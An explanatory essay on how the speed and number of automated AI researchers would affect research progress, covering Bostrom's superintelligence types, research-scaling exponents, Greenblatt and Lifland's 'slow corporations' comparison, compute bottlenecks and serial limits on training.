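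Checking the result takes time too. In *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* (2026), the fastest tool built a small web application in six and a half minutes on average. A person needed 14 to 19 minutes to check a note-taking application properly. If building takes six and a half minutes and checking takes 14, building instantly would make the whole job only about 1.5 times faster. Companies can skip such checks or leave them to another AI system, but then they must trust the result more.

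### Speed and collective superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which thinks faster than people, from a collective superintelligence, which does more at once. The EA Forum's definition of a speed superintelligence comes from this book. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many fields, and it does best at problems that divide into parts. Bostrom also describes a quality superintelligence, which is simply much cleverer than people.

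A fast mind can do the work of a group by taking each member's part in turn, but a group can't speed up steps that depend on each other. For the same total amount of thinking, one fast mind is therefore at least as useful as many slower ones, apart from the benefits of diversity.

Faster thinking helps less when the work involves waiting. To a mind running a hundred times as fast as a person, a ten-minute test would seem to take almost 17 hours. Bostrom suggests that a speed superintelligence might cope with a slow world by living in a virtual one or by being very small.

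Bostrom illustrates collective superintelligence with an imaginary planet, MegaEarth, that has a million times as many people as Earth. If a genius like Newton or Einstein appears once in every ten billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive at once, and he expects new ideas to come very quickly. One reader objected that far more people compose music today than in eighteenth-century Vienna, with better training, yet the world doesn't have a thousand Mozarts. The reader thought the limit was how many discoveries other people can notice and build on.

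### What extra researchers add

In a simple formula for this limit, the rate of research progress is proportional to L<sup>m</sup>, where L is the number of researchers working side by side. If m is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate. If m is less than 1, doubling the number less than doubles the rate, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other. If every researcher becomes s times as fast and everything they need keeps pace, progress speeds up by the full factor s, because the same work happens in less time.

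At m = 0.5, ten thousand copies of a researcher make progress 100 times as fast as one. A single researcher running 100 times as fast progresses just as quickly with a hundredth of the labour.

| m | Gain from 10,000 copies | Copies that match one researcher at 100 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16 | 4.6 million |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.7 | 630 | 720 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 |

So a lot depends on m, and nobody knows it well. The economist Samuel Kortum reported in 1993 that most estimates of how strongly patents respond to research spending lay between 0.1 and 0.6. An estimate of 0.5 means that 1 percent more spending leads to about half a percent more patents. But patents represent different amounts of progress, and a company that doubles its research spending may be paying higher salaries rather than employing twice as many people.

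The historical decline in major advances per scientist can't be used to calculate m. The reader who objected to MegaEarth counted major advances in four published lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, which might seem to imply an even lower value of m. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries, which would lower the number per scientist even if scientists never got in each other's way.

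In some fields, m may also be high. Suppose researchers pursue separate projects and only the best one matters. If a project ten times as valuable is ten times as rare, the value of the best project grows roughly in proportion to the number of projects, so m is close to 1. If such a project is a hundred times as rare, the value grows with the square root of the number of projects, and m is 0.5. But this models lucky finds, and running more projects doesn't shorten the time any one of them takes.

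The value may also fall as a group grows. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland assume 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 staff and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. They chose these figures to be cautious about the benefit of very large groups.

### Research that needs years in a row

A constant m can't describe research that has a minimum length. One AI safety researcher illustrated this with a toy model of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In the model, solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years, of which 900 divide into separate five-year projects. The other 100 make up four projects that each take 25 consecutive years, because later ideas within each project depend on earlier ones.

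Forty people could finish in 25 years, with four working on the long projects and the other 36 each completing five short ones. A thousand people wouldn't finish any sooner. If advanced AI were 26 years away, anything that brought it forward by two years would leave too little time for the long projects, even if it completed all the short ones.

The researcher's examples of serial work are theories that depend on finding the right concepts, such as general relativity. A field may build on a slightly wrong idea until a new generation, trained in the old methods, finds a better one. If this has to happen three times, human researchers won't finish in five years, however many join. Observing how existing AI systems behave is easier to divide among many people. The researcher also says that skilled people in alignment tend to start new lines of work instead of extending each other's, so having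 four times as many doesn't cut the time to a quarter.

Critics replied that separate lines of work improve the chance that one succeeds, and that much existing theory was confused and needed experiments more than time. Both points are compatible with the toy model, since a field can benefit from many attempts even when each takes years. The model's 25-year figure is also made up, so the model explains why serial time could matter but not how much of it alignment needs.

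AI researchers would speed up research more if they were fast as well as numerous. At 50 times human speed, they would do 25 years of human thinking in six months. A project that depends on years of experiments would gain much less.

### Slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland consider the value of fast researchers by imagining slow ones. Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. They compare three companies that each have 10 million H100-years of computing power to use. An H100-year is what one H100 GPU can do in a year.

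| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Time each has to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Ability | Nobody above today's median | As at a leading AI company | Everyone among the world's best |

AutomatedCorp stands for a company with 200,000 AI researchers that run at 50 times human speed, so it fits 50 years of work into one. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to improve its algorithms as much as SlowCorp does. He argues that going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should make a similar difference. He expects AutomatedCorp to progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and probably about 20 times.

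That guess already includes large losses. With the exponent of 0.3, 50 times as many staff do 3.2 times as much work, and working 50 times as fast raises this to about 160 times. If 160 times the effective labour and better researchers produce only 20 times the progress, something else must be holding progress back.

The comparison could still be lopsided. A week is too short for people to start a project properly, so SlowCorp might do worse than the shortage of time alone implies. Losing the best researchers may also hurt more than improving the average ones helps. And if a company has the right balance of staff and computers, a shortage of staff does more harm than a surplus does good. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where a hundred times less water ruins the crop but a hundred times more hardly helps. They doubt that AI companies have such a balance, because AI research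 kept progressing while the computing power it used grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years.

They also imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than people and have only median researchers. The aliens could object that faster researchers would run out of useful things to do, but people can see that they would be wrong. Anyone who makes the same objection about AI needs a reason to think returns start to diminish at human speed in particular.

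Critics answered that SlowCorp is slow both because it has less labour and because its methods suit a company with far more labour per chip. AutomatedCorp would reverse only the shortage of labour. It too would start with methods made for a different balance of labour and chips, although it would have plenty of time to develop better ones. This is a good reason to doubt that AutomatedCorp's speedup would fully match SlowCorp's slowdown. The argument is still useful because anyone who expects little from automation has to explain why SlowCorp would do almost as well as NormalCorp, but its numbers are guesses that no company has tested.

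### Total thinking or fast thinking

Erdil would instead compare these companies by their total computation. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, he argues that AI would think faster than humanity in an important sense if all AI systems together did far more arithmetic than all human brains. He estimates that eight billion brains do about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations a second, as many as eight billion H100s, so AutomatedCorp's 10 million H100s would equal only 10 million brains.

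Total arithmetic is a good measure of how many jobs AI could do at once, but it doesn't distinguish between a few fast researchers and many slow ones. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its computing power to run researchers, which is enough for 10 million at human speed or 200,000 at 50 times that speed. Both arrangements do the same amount of thinking, but if m stays at 0.3, the slow researchers provide about 10 times NormalCorp's effective labour and the fast ones about 160 times. The choice makes no difference only if m is 1.

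However, speed costs extra. Anthropic charges double to run Claude Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times its standard speed. A company with a fixed budget would get half as many tokens, and each copy would use them 2.5 times as quickly, so the company could run a fifth as many copies. Its progress would be multiplied by 2.5 × (1/5)<sup>m</sup>, a gain of 54 percent at m = 0.3 and 12 percent at m = 0.5, but a loss of 19 percent at m = 0.7. Erdil is clearly right to prefer throughput when another small gain in speed costs hundreds of times as much.

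### Whether experiments hold back automated research

AI research needs chips for experiments as well as for thinking. This could limit a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, and the better software speeds up further improvement, without any new hardware. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, treats the need for large experiments as one of the strongest objections to this possibility. Beyond some point, more or faster researchers might not speed up progress, because they would be waiting for chips.

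Economists often model this kind of limit with a formula for two inputs that partly replace each other. Let K be computing power and L be research labour, both equal to 1 today. If the two matter equally at the start, the rate of progress is

R = (½K<sup>ρ</sup> + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

When ρ is negative, a shortage of one input limits what the other can achieve. If labour grows without limit and computing power stays the same, progress can't rise above 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup> times its present rate. The limit is 2 at ρ = −1, 4 at ρ = −0.5 and 32 at ρ = −0.2. If ρ is zero or more, there is no limit. The dispute is therefore largely about how well thinking can replace experiments, for example by choosing better ones, running them on smaller models or finding errors before they waste a run.

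One critic showed how this formula can mislead, using an imaginary world with as many chips as ours but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks at a tenth of a real researcher's speed. Bob could set his own labour to 1, choose ρ = −1 and conclude that no number of brilliant researchers could more than double his progress. But a real AI company with 4,000 people would surely make far more than twice Bob's progress. The formula gives a low limit only if labour and chips are in balance now, which needs separate evidence.

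Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that private research and development accounts for only about 10 percent of productivity growth, while 50 percent comes from giving workers more machines, buildings and other capital. Much research needs equipment and laboratories as well as researchers. This is good evidence that automated researchers alone wouldn't transform the whole economy quickly. It is weaker evidence about AI software, where most of the equipment is computers that the company already owns.

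In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten. Greenblatt and Lifland also find it hard to see how the first year would bring less than three years' progress if automation makes research more than 20 times as fast. These forecasts are much lower than the speed of the imagined researchers would suggest, which is reasonable because much of the work isn't thinking.

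### Serial steps in training

Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore limits on how far a training run can be divided among chips. In practice, training also involves a serial chain of updates. In each update, the program tests the model on a batch of examples, works out how each weight should change to reduce the errors, and adjusts all the weights slightly. The next update has to start from the new weights.

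More chips can process a larger batch in the same time, and a larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of the best direction to move in. But once the estimate is accurate enough, further examples add little. The program still can't take a much longer step, because the best direction changes along the way.

In 2018 Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described this with a critical batch size B<sub>c</sub>. If S<sub>min</sub> is the smallest number of updates that could train the model to a given quality, a batch of size B needs about

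S = S<sub>min</sub> × (1 + B<sub>c</sub>/B)

updates. Suppose S<sub>min</sub> is 100,000 and the critical batch is 10 million tokens:

| Batch | Updates in a row | Total tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 1,100,000 | 1.1 trillion |
| 10 million | 200,000 | 2 trillion |
| 100 million | 110,000 | 11 trillion |
| No limit | 100,000 | No limit |

Increasing the batch size from 1 million to 10 million tokens cuts the number of updates by more than 80 percent and almost doubles the work. The next tenfold increase cuts the number of updates by less than half and multiplies the work by 5.5.

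The critical batch size changes during training and varies by task. William Merrill and colleagues reported in 2025 that it starts near zero, rises quickly early in training and then levels off. By enlarging the batch as training went on, they trained a model with a billion weights using 43 percent fewer updates. McCandlish and colleagues had found that the critical size ranged from tens of thousands of images in image recognition to millions of game moments in a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2.

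DeepSeek-V3, for example, learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in batches that grew to about 63 million, so it made about 240,000 updates in a row. The run took around 54 days on 2,048 GPUs, or almost 20 seconds per update. If enough chips could do each update in one second, the run would take less than three days. Communication between the chips limits this speedup, as it does when a model writes text. Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph calculated in 2024 that three-month training runs would start to lose efficiency above about 10<sup>28</sup> operations, roughly a hundred times the largest run at that time, and would be impossible above about 10<sup>31</sup>. Larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers could raise these limits.

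Reinforcement learning on long tasks has much slower steps. Each update has to wait for whole attempts to end, however many run at once. ByteDance's updates took four hours each for chains of about 100,000 tokens, and at that rate 1,000 updates would take more than five months. More chips could shorten this, but a model that writes 100 tokens a second would still need 17 minutes per chain, or almost 12 days for 1,000 chains in a row. If each attempt took eight hours, 1,000 updates would take 11 months.

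The update also has to wait for the slowest attempt. In Zhu and colleagues' record, one request in a hundred took at least 44 minutes, ten times the average, and a batch of 500 similar attempts would almost always include one that long. Developers can avoid some of this wait. Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, from 2025, saved unfinished attempts and continued them after the next update, and other systems start new attempts while old ones are still running. This keeps the chips busy, but part of each update then comes from attempts by an older version of the model. If the weights have changed a lot since, those attempts are less useful for working out what the current model should do differently.

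A faster model shortens only the thinking time in each attempt. If each attempt divided its time as the developers in Zhu and colleagues' study did, generating tokens ten times faster would cut the 11 months of eight-hour attempts to about seven months.
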